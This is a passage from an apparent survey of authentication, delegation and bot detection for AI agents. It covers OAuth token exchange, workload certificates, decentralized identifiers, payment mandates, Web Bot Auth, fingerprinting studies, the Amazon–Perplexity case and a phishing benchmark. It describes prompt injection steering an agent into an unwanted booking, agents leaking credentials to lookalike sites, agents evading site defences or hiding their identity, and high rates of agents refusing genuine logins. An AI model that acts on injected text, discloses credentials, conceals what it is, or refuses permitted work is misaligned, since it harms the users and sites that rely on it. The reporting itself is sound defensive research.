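The service has less evidence about the travel agent. The authorization server's signature protects the travel agent's name from later changes, but the service receives nothing that the travel agent signed. Jones and colleagues also specify that earlier actors are listed for information only and must not affect access decisions. Under the standard, the payment service therefore cannot use distrust of the travel agent as a reason to refuse the payment. The authorization server would have to apply any rule against the travel agent when the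 payment agent requests token 3.

Cancelling access is harder still because an exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If Ana cuts off the travel agent just after the payment agent receives token 3, that token keeps working until it expires, unless her firm has built a way to pass on the cancellation. The standard's examples include one token that lasts a minute and another that lasts an hour. The standard also lets operators accept exchanges from programs that have not authenticated, though it warns that a thief could then trade one stolen token for others.

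*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) covers requests that pass through several programs or companies. If several small programs inside the payment service handle the request, they should exchange the access token for a transaction token instead of passing it around. The transaction token fixes details such as the amount, so someone who finds a copy in a log cannot use it to pay a different sum. If the payment agent belongs to another company, the travel agent can ask its own authorization server for a signed grant and present that to the other company's server, which then issues a token. This works only if the other company's server already trusts the travel agent's server.

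Even then, the companies may record the chain differently. McGuinness (2026) points out that existing specifications define no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types, or to mark whether an actor is an agent. His draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, sets out rules for both.

### Workload certificates

Each exchange assumed that the agents had credentials of their own. Companies already issue such credentials to workloads, the programs running in their data centres. The established system is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) lists Uber, Stripe and Netflix among SPIFFE's users. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is a more general set of specifications from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload and give it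 exactly one WIMSE identifier, which can be a SPIFFE identifier.

The company that runs the agent also runs the issuer. Before issuing a credential, the issuer gathers evidence about the running program, such as where it runs and which software it contains, and checks this against the company's policy. It then signs a certificate or token that binds the agent's name to a public key. The agent can use mutual TLS to prove that it holds the matching private key. If a proxy interrupts the encrypted connection, the agent can sign each request instead. In WIMSE's method for signing web requests, the signature covers a digest of the request's contents, so changing one seat to five would invalidate it. DPoP would not detect that change.

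These credentials expire quickly, and the issuer can refuse to renew them, which Kasselman and colleagues regard as an alternative to revocation. A thief who copies the private key can still pose as the agent until the certificate expires. Special hardware makes keys harder to copy, but the proposal does not require it. One SPIFFE format is a bearer token, which a thief can use without any key. An attacker who controls the running program may be able to pose as the agent for longer, because the issuer could keep renewing the program's credentials. The model must never have access to the credentials, so that a prompt injection cannot make it reveal them.

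A workload certificate identifies the program but not Ana, so the agent also needs an OAuth token. Otsuka and colleagues add that the certificate authenticates the container, not its contents. Kasselman and colleagues give engineers recommendations but do not test them against attacks.

### Decentralized identifiers

Workload certificates work best where one organisation runs the issuer, or where several organisations have agreed to trust each other's issuers. A decentralized identifier (DID) is meant for parties without such an arrangement. Its owner creates it and publishes a record listing its public keys. Other parties can then issue verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about the owner.

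In *AgentDID*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built such a system for agents, with the records on the Ethereum blockchain. An agent's owner, who may be a person or organisation, generates two key pairs. The administrative key can change the public record, so a thief who has it can take over the identity. The operational key signs the agent's everyday messages, and a thief who has it can pose as the agent until the owner replaces the key.

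Issuers check what the agent claims about itself before they sign a credential. They confirm who created it, send test queries to its tools, run benchmarks, and look in its output for a watermark, a hidden pattern that shows which model wrote the text. Another agent can verify the identity by sending a random challenge, which the first agent signs together with its credentials. The verifier looks up the first agent's public key to check the signature, then checks that each credential belongs to this agent, has not expired and comes from an issuer on the verifier's own list of trusted issuers. The verifier still has to trust those issuers, although the paper's title calls the system trustless.

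The listed checks do not test whether an issuer has withdrawn a credential early. The prototype also keeps records in memory after looking them up, so it might accept an old key for a while after it has been replaced.

In 100 trials on an Ethereum test network, registering an identity took 15.37 seconds on average and would have cost about $0.88 at typical prices on the main network. Authentication took about 6.5 seconds, most of it spent waiting for the blockchain. Checking whether the agent was ready to work and shared the same context brought the total to about 13.5 seconds. That total stayed steady as the researchers went from one pair of agents to 50 at once. Ana would hardly notice this delay at the start of a booking, but it would be a serious burden on every tool call.

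Xu and colleagues offer a proof that impersonation is infeasible if the signatures and other components are secure and the issuers do their jobs correctly. They did not test the system by attacking it. The proof does not seem to cover forwarded challenges. In the protocol as they describe it, the agent signs the challenge but not the name of the verifier that sent it, so an impostor could pass a payment service's challenge to the agent and return the agent's answer as its own.

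### Tokens that record each delegation

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) lets agents delegate without asking an authorization server each time. Ana's system signs the first block of a token, which sets the permissions, a budget, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations. The travel agent then adds a block, signed with its own key, that names the payment agent and narrows the permissions. The payment service verifies every signature and rejects the token if any block allows more than an earlier one did. The service also receives the travel agent's own signature, which it doesn't in the OAuth exchange.

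The payment service needs the agents' public keys to verify their signatures. A long-lived agent publishes its keys in a signed file on its operator's website, while a short-lived one can use its public key as its name. Prakash argues that the file's signature would expose a forgery if an attacker took over the website, but this works only if the payment service already knows the genuine key. Otherwise, the attacker could publish a new key and sign the file with it.

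Each AIP budget also limits only one token. AIP does not add up what several agents spend, so the surrounding software has to enforce the total. For example, with €900 to delegate, the travel agent could give two payment agents valid tokens for €500 each, which together would allow €1,000. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that reserves each amount against an overall limit before issuing a single-use credential.

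A thief who obtains an agent's key can use the permissions in the tokens it holds, or delegate them further, until the tokens expire. A thief with the key that signed the first block could also create new grants. Someone who copies a token may be able to replay it until it expires, even without a key. Prakash recommends that tokens last less than an hour. In AIP, an agent's file can point to a list of revoked keys, but Prakash's software does not enforce checking that list.

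AIP added little overhead to tool calls, about 0.2 milliseconds on a single machine. In ten runs where one agent delegated to another using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, it added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to a total of 2,749. Each delegation made the token 340 to 380 bytes longer.

Prakash also made 600 attack attempts, and AIP rejected all of them. The attempts repeated six kinds of attack 100 times each against fixed rules, so the result is closer to six tests than to 600. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds, but they did not stop an agent from exceeding the maximum number of delegations or from leaving out the reason for one. Ordinary tokens have no equivalent to these two AIP rules, so the comparison shows an extra feature more than better resistance to impostors. None of the attacks used a stolen key, replayed a token that was still valid, or tricked an agent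 into misusing its permissions.

### Signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals with permission for a purchase. According to *Provable Authority*, it expresses the user's authorization as a signed mandate. The mandate contains a hash of the transaction and is tied to a key, and the protocol returns receipts. In simplified form, Ana would sign

*h* = Hash(hotel, dates, price, payee)

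The party that handles the payment can recompute the hash from the actual order. If someone has raised the price from €380 to €480, the hashes differ and the mandate does not cover the order. A thief who steals the agent's key and a mandate can present the mandate but cannot change what it pays for. Ana's signing key is far more valuable to a thief, who could use it to write new mandates.

A copied mandate could still lead to a second payment for the same room. *Provable Authority* cites work by Lan and colleagues that extends AP2 with single-use enforcement and a check that ties the mandate to its context. They were concerned with simultaneous requests, because two copies might both pass before the system records either as used. Single use prevents a mandate from being reused after payment, but if Ana changes her mind before then, the mandate has to expire or someone has to cancel it.

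Mandates give the most precise evidence of consent when Ana has seen the order. If she asks the agent to choose a hotel while she sleeps, she can sign only general limits, and the agent decides the rest. Visa also has a payment protocol, which authenticates agents to merchants, and OpenAI and Stripe have one that standardizes the checkout.

### Whether to extend existing standards

Kasselman and colleagues argue that many agent projects reinvent existing methods in isolation, which is likely to produce incompatible products and lose decades of experience with identity systems. They propose combining WIMSE, SPIFFE and OAuth and writing new standards only for the gaps. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* similarly argues that delegation to agents need not differ much from how a calendar app gets access to a calendar. By September 2026, the IETF's WIMSE working group had adopted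 the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version.

Prakash thinks OAuth has three structural faults: companies need an authorization server for each trust domain and must agree in advance to trust each other's servers; token exchange leaves no record of the original delegation chain; and only the authorization server can narrow a permission. The second claim is too strong, because nested *act* fields can record the chain. But an authorization server may omit these fields, and services must not base access decisions on the earlier names in them. Like Otsuka and colleagues, Prakash also criticised the IETF draft for its unfinished security section. The July version has a security section, but it mostly refers readers to the security advice in the standards the draft combines.

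Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *InterSAGE* that a service may need to know who developed an agent, which code it runs and who operates it. An OAuth client ID identifies only an application, and a SPIFFE certificate only a running program. They propose an identity card with separate signatures for the developer, the code, the operator and the setting in which the agent runs, so an attacker who took over the operator's systems could not claim that another developer had made the agent. The design has no published benchmarks yet. The same group had earlier built a system on a blockchain and found that its delays, fees and need for a shared ledger limited where people could use it. AgentDID also depends on a shared ledger.

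Both sides have a stake in this choice. Okta and Ping Identity, which sell identity services, employ two of the IETF draft's authors, and Prakash and Zou and colleagues promote their own designs. For agents within one firm, or between firms that already trust each other's servers, extending OAuth is the better choice because the software exists and operators know many of its faults. AIP's chained signatures have an advantage when agents of unconnected companies pass authority along, but nobody has tested them in that setting. Prakash himself presents AIP as a complement to MCP's OAuth login.

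Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the OpenID Foundation's proposals for tokens that show an agent is acting on a user's behalf. South and colleagues wrote their report for the same foundation. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the proposals depend on asking the user for approval over a separate channel, such as a phone, and that people cannot answer as fast as agents can ask. Neither side has solved this problem, and a new token format would not make users answer faster.

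### Verified owners and national registers

A chain of valid tokens may lead back to an account without showing who is legally responsible for it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering every agent as a legal object belonging to one or more identified people or companies. Each agent would carry legal terms that computers can evaluate whenever it acts. The paper calls on governments to provide an independent register, make registration a condition of economic participation, and use revocation to end an agent's authority. It also argues that organisations should admit only registered agents.

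Otsuka and colleagues describe an existing commercial version, the "Know Your Agent" service from the company Vouched, which checks the identity of software much as banks check the identity of customers.

A register would help a hotel find out whom to sue, but a registration number alone would not stop spoofing, because an impostor could copy it. The agent would also have to prove that it holds a key listed in the register. Criminals could leave their agents unregistered, or register them through a company set up for the purpose. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits, and say that it still needs a threat model and empirical validation.

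The main objection is privacy. If Ana's agent showed the same number to an airline, a pharmacy and a political bookshop, the three businesses could combine their records of her. A leak from the register could reveal her name. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that repeated checks can expose patterns in an agent's behaviour even if no name is revealed.

Supporters can reply that a hotel usually needs to know only that somebody is accountable, not who. Jones and colleagues allow a token to represent a pseudonymous user. Kasselman and colleagues recommend opaque tokens where a service should learn as little as possible. The service cannot read such a token, so it asks the authorization server for the facts it needs. Ana's agent could therefore use a different number at each company, and a court could order the registrar to name her after a fraud. Separate numbers make it hard for the companies to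 match their records, but the authorization server can still learn which companies her agent uses. The reply therefore justifies rejecting a single public number for every agent, but it does not fully answer the objection.

### Valid authority for an unwanted purchase

Suppose hidden text on a hotel's web page causes the travel agent to book a worse room for €395. The travel agent asks the payment agent to pay, and the price is within the €400 limit. Ana never wanted this room, but both agents are genuine, she granted the authority, and every signature is valid.

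None of these systems can detect the mistake from the credentials alone. Prakash says AIP does not protect against misuse that stays within granted permissions. Otsuka and colleagues explain that the same model can respond differently to the same input, so a credential showing what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. *SoulAuth* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an identity for agents that survives changes of key and software, but it also leaves open what an agent may do to other systems.

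Asking Ana to approve the specific room would narrow the gap. According to Kasselman and colleagues, the authorization server has to obtain or confirm her approval, for example through a notification on her phone, and tie it to a grant that the payment service can verify. A click in the agent's own window does not count as authorization. Ana could then notice if the hotel is wrong, unless she approves out of habit.

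The alternative is to make the original grant more exact. A token can hold a price limit, a date and a payee, but "a quiet hotel near the conference" is hard to translate into permissions. Kasselman and colleagues expect the agent to turn a task into a list of permissions during planning, before it requests access, but their framework does not cover how. If the planner misinterprets Ana's request, or has already read the malicious page, it can request the wrong permissions and receive valid credentials for them.

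## How websites tell agents from people and from one another

When Ana's agent opens the hotel's website in a browser, it requests pages as Ana's own browser would, without presenting any of these tokens or certificates. The site has to determine from the requests whether a person, an agent or a search crawler sent them. The hotel may want to accept bookings from agents but block programs that copy its whole price list.

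### Labels and network addresses

Nearly every web request includes a user-agent string, a short label giving the visiting program's name. ("User agent" means a browser or any other program that fetches pages.) OpenAI, for example, documents three labels for its crawlers, including GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot. The program supplies its own label and the web's basic protocol does not check it, so a program can copy the label of Chrome or Google's crawler, which is called user-agent spoofing. Spoofing undermines robots.txt, the file in which a site lists, by label, which programs should stay away from certain pages. *Whose Agent Are You* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Cloudflare, which sells protection against bots, that the AI company Perplexity got around such files by posing as ordinary users.

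Many agents send an ordinary browser label without copying it, because they run inside a real browser built on the same code as Chrome. The label is accurate, but a website can't use it to tell the agent from a person.

A network address is harder to fake, because the site sends its reply to that address and an impostor elsewhere would not receive it. Some operators publish the addresses their crawlers use, so a site can check a visitor that claims to be Google's crawler against Google's list. This works for crawlers that run in their operator's data centres, but an agent on Ana's laptop uses her home address. Cloud agents can also visit from many networks. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) recorded visits from the cloud version of the agent Browser Use through 35 different networks, and from another agent, Skyvern, through 34.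 Both companies route traffic through residential connections. ChatGPT Agent always came from a single network, which belonged to Cloudflare, not OpenAI.

### Tracing scrapers by the facts they collect

A site's logs show which labels its visitors sent, but not which companies received the content. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) connected the two in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*. They set up 20 websites about fictitious people and companies, each with ten blanks for details such as a home town or favourite food. The server filled the blanks differently for each visitor, counting every combination of label and network as a separate visitor. One scraper might read that Alice came from New York, and another that she came from Los Angeles. If a chatbot later said she came from Los Angeles, its information had probably come through the second scraper.

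Each site received about 592 distinct visitors. After two months, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about the invented people and companies. They linked a chatbot to a visitor only if it repeated at least two details served to that visitor, because a chatbot guessing at random could easily match one detail served to some visitor but would rarely match two served to the same visitor.

Eighteen of the chatbots returned usable details. Ten labels matched crawlers that the chatbot's own company had declared. Six chatbots repeated content served to visitors with ordinary browser labels, and one of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi, repeated content served under eight kinds of browser label. Ten chatbots returned content served to search engines' crawlers, in several cases with no public sign of a link between the chatbot's company and the search engine's. Seiden and colleagues checked whether someone had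 faked those crawler labels. All the matched visits labelled as Google's crawler came from Google's main network, so the chatbots had most likely read search results.

The method shows which visitor collected a fact, but not who ran the visitor. Seiden and colleagues infer that Kimi rotates its labels, possibly to avoid detection. Kimi's developer could also have bought the content from a scraping company that does so. Either way, a site owner who blocks only the declared crawlers will miss some of the traffic that feeds chatbots. Blocking access later did not help much either. Twelve of the 18 chatbots kept returning content both from sites the researchers had taken offline and from sites where they had added a robots.txt ban, probably because the chatbots or a search engine had already stored it.

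### Signed requests with Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth replaces the self-written label with a digital signature. Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare announced the first drafts on an internet standards mailing list in May 2025 (Meunier, 2025). He wrote the current proposal, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, with Sandor Major of Google (Meunier and Major, 2026). In simplified form, a signed visit to the hotel has four steps.

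1. The company that operates the agent generates a key pair and publishes the public key in a file, called a key directory, at a standard address on its own web domain.
2. The agent's software adds a header called Signature-Agent to each request, which tells the hotel where to find the directory.
3. The software signs chosen parts of the request, together with an expiry time.
4. The hotel's server fetches the public key, or uses a copy it has stored, then verifies the signature and checks that it has not expired.

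The signature might cover these items:

*s* = Sign(operator's private key; hotel's domain, directory address, time of signing, expiry)

The signature names the site it is for, so a dishonest site cannot take a request it receives and reuse it at the hotel. The signature also expires, which limits replay. As with DPoP, the hotel relies on the encrypted connection to protect anything the signature doesn't cover, such as the contents of a booking form.

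A valid signature proves that the sender of a request had access to the private key matching a public key on the agent operator's domain. The website must still decide whether to trust that domain, since a fraudster can publish a key on a lookalike domain.

The signature also does not identify Ana. An operator with a million customers can sign all their requests with the same key, including those of a customer using a stolen payment card. The hotel cannot tell from the signature whether the agent has come to book one room or copy every price, and an agent manipulated by a prompt injection will sign its requests as usual. To know who authorized a booking, the hotel also needs one of the delegation credentials.

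Agents that run on users' own computers are harder to authenticate, as they are with MCP, because the operator would have to either sign requests on its own servers or give each installation its own key.

### The standard and its adoption

Web Bot Auth is still a draft, but the method it uses to sign web requests, HTTP Message Signatures, has been a published internet standard since 2024. The IETF has a working group on the subject, but Meunier and Major submitted their earlier draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture*, as individuals. It had no formal standing and has expired. Its replacement dates from June 2026, and the second version, which the IETF also lists under Meunier's name, covers the header and the key directory's format and standard address in one document.

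Adoption of the signatures is uneven. Bot-detection companies, including HUMAN and DataDome, have added support for them. Fayolle and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent sent them, but Cloudflare's Turnstile check still left it waiting indefinitely. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) lists OpenAI's Atlas browser, Perplexity's Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern as agents that do not take part. Operators that do take part can also choose which requests to sign, so a missing signature is no evidence that the visitor is human.

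### Recognising agents that do not identify themselves

A site can also look for incidental traces that a program leaves. A fingerprint is a set of such traces that together are typical of one kind of visitor. Some traces are in the request headers, the lines of information sent with each request. Others are in the opening message of the encrypted connection, where the visitor lists the encryption methods it supports. Once a page has loaded, a script on it can read browser properties such as screen size and number of processor cores, and record how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse.

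Three studies from 2026 tested how well these traces identify agents. In each, researchers sent agents and people to a website they controlled, trained a program on part of the recordings, and had it classify the rest.

Kang and colleagues compared six agents: AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and the computer-use agents of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Each made 30 runs through seven pages with small tasks, such as finding a button that appears only when the mouse is over a panel. Thirty people did the same tasks, and three traditional crawlers made 30 visits each.

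Some agents were easy to identify from their request headers. Browsers add headers that give the reason for a request, such as a user opening a page or a page needing an image. In 89% of Browser Use's requests, the researchers considered the combination of these headers impossible for a real browser. The other five agents sent no such combinations. The 89% may be somewhat too high, because one of the rules flags every page opened without a marker for a user's action, and ordinary browsers omit that marker when a script opens the page. In 93% of AutoGen's requests, the user-agent string named one browser and another header named a different one.

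Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had nearly identical headers and encryption handshakes, and a classifier using either of these signals never correctly identified Gemini. The timing of their requests separated the three agents fairly well. Their behaviour, such as how far they moved the mouse and how many keys they pressed, separated them without error.

In FP-Agent, a larger study by Wang and colleagues, seven agents each made 1,000 visits to a site where they booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum, and 56 students did the same tasks. Browser properties did not always distinguish Atlas, Browser Use and Claude's Chrome extension, because all three produced the same fingerprint on the same Mac. The agents' behaviour was much more distinctive. Some agents pasted text where a person would type, and the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, while the students' pointers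 moved across the page.

Fayolle and colleagues studied defences as well as fingerprints. They built honeysites, decoy websites that no ordinary visitor would find, and gave them different defences. They sent 12 tools to the sites, six of them AI agents, and analysed 1,383 visits from January and February 2026. They wanted to know what a site can learn from a single request and page load, so they did not record behaviour.

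The table shows how well each kind of trace identified the visitor. Accuracy is the share of visits classified correctly. The F1 score, where 1 is perfect, combines the share of identifications that were right with the share of each group that the classifier found.

| Trace | Kang and colleagues (accuracy) | Wang and colleagues (F1) | Fayolle and colleagues (accuracy) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Network address | – | – | 59.6% |
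| Encryption handshake | 76.7% | – | 45.4% |
| Request headers | 82.0% | – | Included in browser properties |
| Timing of requests | 85.7% | – | – |
| Browser properties | – | 0.82 | 93.1% |
| Behaviour | 100% | 0.999 | – |
| All traces together | 100% | 1.000 | 99.3% |

The studies used different agents and categories, so small differences between columns mean little. But in the two studies that tested both kinds of evidence, by Kang and colleagues and by Fayolle and colleagues, the information a site's scripts could observe after a page loaded identified visitors better than the information the site could see beforehand.

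### How far to trust these scores

The near-perfect scores come from favourable conditions, since every visitor in the tests belonged to a category that the classifier had been trained on. A hotel's site would also get new agents, new versions of old ones, and people with unusual browsers or disabilities that affect how they type and point.

The human samples were particularly narrow. The 30 participants in the study by Kang and colleagues used the researchers' own laptop, so the "human" headers and handshakes came from essentially one computer. Fayolle and colleagues made the human visits themselves on two Linux machines. Wang and colleagues let their students use their own computers, but the students were all undergraduates at one university. None of the studies can be used to estimate how often a public website would mistake a human visitor for an agent. Where agents are rare, even a low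 error rate could lead a site to flag more people than agents.

Some of the behaviour that seems distinctive to an agent may also come from the test. Four of the six agents that Kang and colleagues compared skipped the last task in every run, so the classifier could use the pages visited to help identify them. Wang and colleagues tested for dependence on the task by training their classifier on two tasks and testing it on the third. With flight booking as the unfamiliar task, the F1 score for behaviour alone fell from 0.999 to 0.63. Adding browser properties recovered most of the loss and kept the score above 0.93 for every unfamiliar task. However, the agents ran on the same few machines in training and testing, which probably helped the classifier.

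Recognition also takes time. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the combined score levelled off after about a minute of activity, while the score based on behaviour alone took about three minutes. Kang and colleagues report an F1 score of just over 0.6 after three requests. That might be good enough to justify an extra check, but hardly to justify refusing a booking. If the site waits a minute before deciding, though, a scraper can copy many prices in that time.

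Fingerprints go out of date within months. Several tools changed noticeably during the four months that Fayolle and colleagues ran their study, and ChatGPT Agent's browser properties changed while Wang and colleagues were measuring them. Neither FP-Agent nor the system built by Kang and colleagues has been tested on later versions of the same agents. Kang and colleagues also left tests against deliberate disguise for future work. Fayolle and colleagues tried the "stealth" modes that some tools offer and found that these often made the tools easier to detect, because the altered properties contradicted one another.

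Even a correct fingerprint match identifies only the software. Browser Use is open source, so a thief's copy can have the same fingerprint as Ana's. A hotel can use a fingerprint to decide how much checking a visitor needs, but not to authenticate Ana's agent.

Fingerprinting also intrudes on people's privacy, since a site has to record everyone's typing and mouse movements to find the agents among them. Kang and colleagues cite an earlier study of 150,000 users that found people lose 78–85% of their anonymity in the first minute of a browsing session. Checking for a signature from the agent would avoid this intrusion, but it would work only for agents that sign.

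### What common defences stop

On the honeysites, robots.txt and blocking by label stopped only Scrapy, a traditional scraping tool that obeys robots.txt by default. A defence called Anubis, which makes each visitor's browser solve a computational puzzle, stopped the simple scrapers but none of the AI agents, because they use full browsers that can solve it. A CAPTCHA made by Prosopo stopped some of the agents. Two agents that run on the user's computer, OpenClaw and Claude's Chrome extension, got past every defence, including two combinations of several defences, although Claude's extension did so with only one of the two models tested.

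In FP-Agent, Wang and colleagues switched on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots, and six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. The controls blocked some requests labelled as coming from Anthropic's and Perplexity's crawlers, but those requests came from the companies' servers, and the agents kept working in the local browser. The researchers contrast this with their own classifier, which recognised all seven agents. The comparison favours the classifier because they had trained it on those agents on the same site, while Cloudflare's free controls mainly target declared crawlers.

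Cloudflare fully blocked only one agent, Manus, which appears in Cloudflare's public directory of verified bots. Wang and colleagues think Cloudflare probably blocked Manus because the agent had identified itself.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

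Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US law against unauthorized access to computers, and a similar California law. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that Perplexity's assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. The customers had asked the assistant to enter their accounts, but in March 2026 a district court held that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission too, and issued a preliminary injunction. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, soon put the injunction on hold.

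On August 4 the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. It reasoned that Perplexity itself probably does not access Amazon, because the customer does so with the help of Perplexity's tool. According to the opinion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but the court left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

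The ruling decided only the injunction, not the whole lawsuit. According to Retail Insight Network, the court limited the ruling to the facts of the case and set no broader principles for AI agents. The court did not hold that an agent may conceal what it is. Its reasoning also might not apply to agents such as ChatGPT Agent, which run in the developer's cloud and not on the user's computer.

Amazon's main argument is that a site's owner should set the terms on which agents enter. In its petition, covered in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, Amazon calls agents powerful, fast-evolving and potentially destructive. Amazon also said in the lawsuit that Perplexity's system posed security risks. Even if the customer has agreed to everything, a good practical reason for agents to identify themselves is that the store can then limit or block the agent without affecting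 the customer.

Perplexity argues that users have the right to choose their own AI. It accuses Amazon of wanting to protect its advertising, which agents do not look at. It also accuses Amazon of trying to stifle competitors to its own AI tools, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026). The Ninth Circuit gave some weight to users' interests, finding that an injunction would limit consumer choice and hold back a new technology. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

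Amazon is right that stores need to recognise agents, and Perplexity has reason to fear that a store will use an agent's identification to shut it out. Web Bot Auth makes the identification trustworthy but leaves the site free to refuse any agent that presents it. If Ana's agent would lose access to the hotel by identifying itself, its developer has little reason to make it do so. A law could require agents to identify themselves and restrict a site's reasons for refusing them, but the Ninth Circuit's ruling does neither.

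## Fake sites and messages that ask an agent for credentials

While the hotel checks who is visiting, Ana's agent has to check that the site belongs to the hotel. A thief can copy the hotel's login page, put it at a similar address and email the agent a link. If the agent enters Ana's password there, the thief can log in to the real site as her. This attack, called phishing, can work on an agent without hidden instructions because logging in is part of the job Ana gave it.

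### What a browser certificate proves

When a browser opens a page over HTTPS, the site presents a certificate from a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to tie public keys to domain names. Before issuing an ordinary certificate, the authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking them to publish a particular value there. The browser checks that the certificate covers the domain in the address and that the site holds the matching private key.

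These checks stop someone on the network from posing as the hotel's domain, but they don't test whether a domain's owner is honest. A thief's site at a lookalike domain can have a valid certificate, and so can an imitation tool server.

The thief can also copy the hotel's photographs, layout and wording exactly, so the address may be the only visible difference. An agent that judges a page by its look or text will miss that difference. An agent that reads the address still needs to know the right one. If the hotel's name appears at one address ending in .com and another ending in .no, the agent can't tell from the addresses alone which one the hotel owns.

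### A vault of passwords and a list of safe destinations

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents send account data to the wrong place. The researchers invented 15 services, including banks, shops and health providers, and gave agents a vault of made-up passwords, identity records, and financial and medical details. For each service, the only authorized destination was its official hostname (the server's name in the web address), reached over HTTPS with a valid certificate.

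Each phishing page had one of eight faults. Six involved the address or the service's identity: a misspelled domain, a different domain ending, lookalike characters, a bare IP address, the service's name under an unrelated domain, or a page for one service on another service's host. In the other two, the hostname was correct, but the page used an unencrypted connection or showed a certificate warning. Every phishing case had a legitimate control with the same service, style of request and safety guidance.

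In the directed test, the user gave the agent an address and asked it to log in. In the autonomous test, the agent had the whole vault and instructions to sort an inbox, where one message led to either a phishing page or a genuine page. The researchers scored each agent on what it submitted rather than what it reported. The leak rate is the share of phishing runs in which the agent disclosed account data. The false-refusal rate is the share of legitimate runs in which it submitted no form.

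| Model | Directed: leaks | Directed: false refusals | Autonomous: leaks | Autonomous: false refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |
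| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7% | 12.8% | 41.4% | 45.3% |

(The last three figures for Llama are averages of its results under the different kinds of safety guidance.)

Every model leaked less when nobody had asked it to log in, but it also completed far fewer genuine logins. "False refusal" is a harsh term here, since an agent that is only sorting Ana's inbox may be right to leave a login to her.

Agents leaked data most often over unencrypted connections. In the directed test, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked data in 9.4% of cases with a misspelled domain, 43.8% with a wrong domain ending and 90.6% with an unencrypted connection. On such a connection, someone on the network can read the password or impersonate the hotel. This danger is real, but it differs from a fake site at another address. Without these cases, Claude Sonnet 5's directed leak rate would be about 10%, roughly half the figure in the table.

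### What the official addresses changed

Ahmed and colleagues also varied the safety guidance. In some runs the agent had no guidance or only general advice to act safely, and it did not have the official domains. In others it received either the official domain with an instruction to compare it with the page's domain, or a tool that made the comparison. The table shows directed leak rates, with false refusals in brackets.

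| Model | No guidance | Official domain and instruction | Checking tool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2% (25.5%) | 12.5% (1.0%) | 12.5% (4.2%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.9% (18.8%) | 12.0% (0.0%) | 12.5% (0.0%) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.1% (0.0%) | 25.0% (0.5%) | 14.1% (0.0%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.9% (25.0%) | 22.4% (1.6%) | 18.8% (1.6%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.3% (14.1%) | 20.3% (7.8%) | 20.3% (1.6%) |
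| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% (3.1%) | 54.7% (0.0%) | 39.1% (4.7%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% (5.2%) | 71.9% (15.6%) | 62.5% (23.4%) |

When given the official domain and the instruction, five of the seven models leaked less and completed more genuine logins. General safety advice had little effect. Because the services were fictional, no model could have learned their domains in training, so the rates without guidance partly reflect missing information. A model might do better with a well-known bank, though perhaps not with a small hotel. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the domain, because it always came with an instruction or a tool.

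The two Claude models still leaked data in about 12.5% of cases, the same as the share of cases with an unencrypted connection. The hostname was correct in the unencrypted cases, and the researchers found that agents that checked the hostname tended to ignore the missing encryption.

Asking for caution was a worse remedy. When users asked GPT-5-mini to vet the site before logging in, its directed leak rate fell from 59.9% with neutral requests to 9.4%, but it failed to complete 46.9% of genuine logins, up from none.

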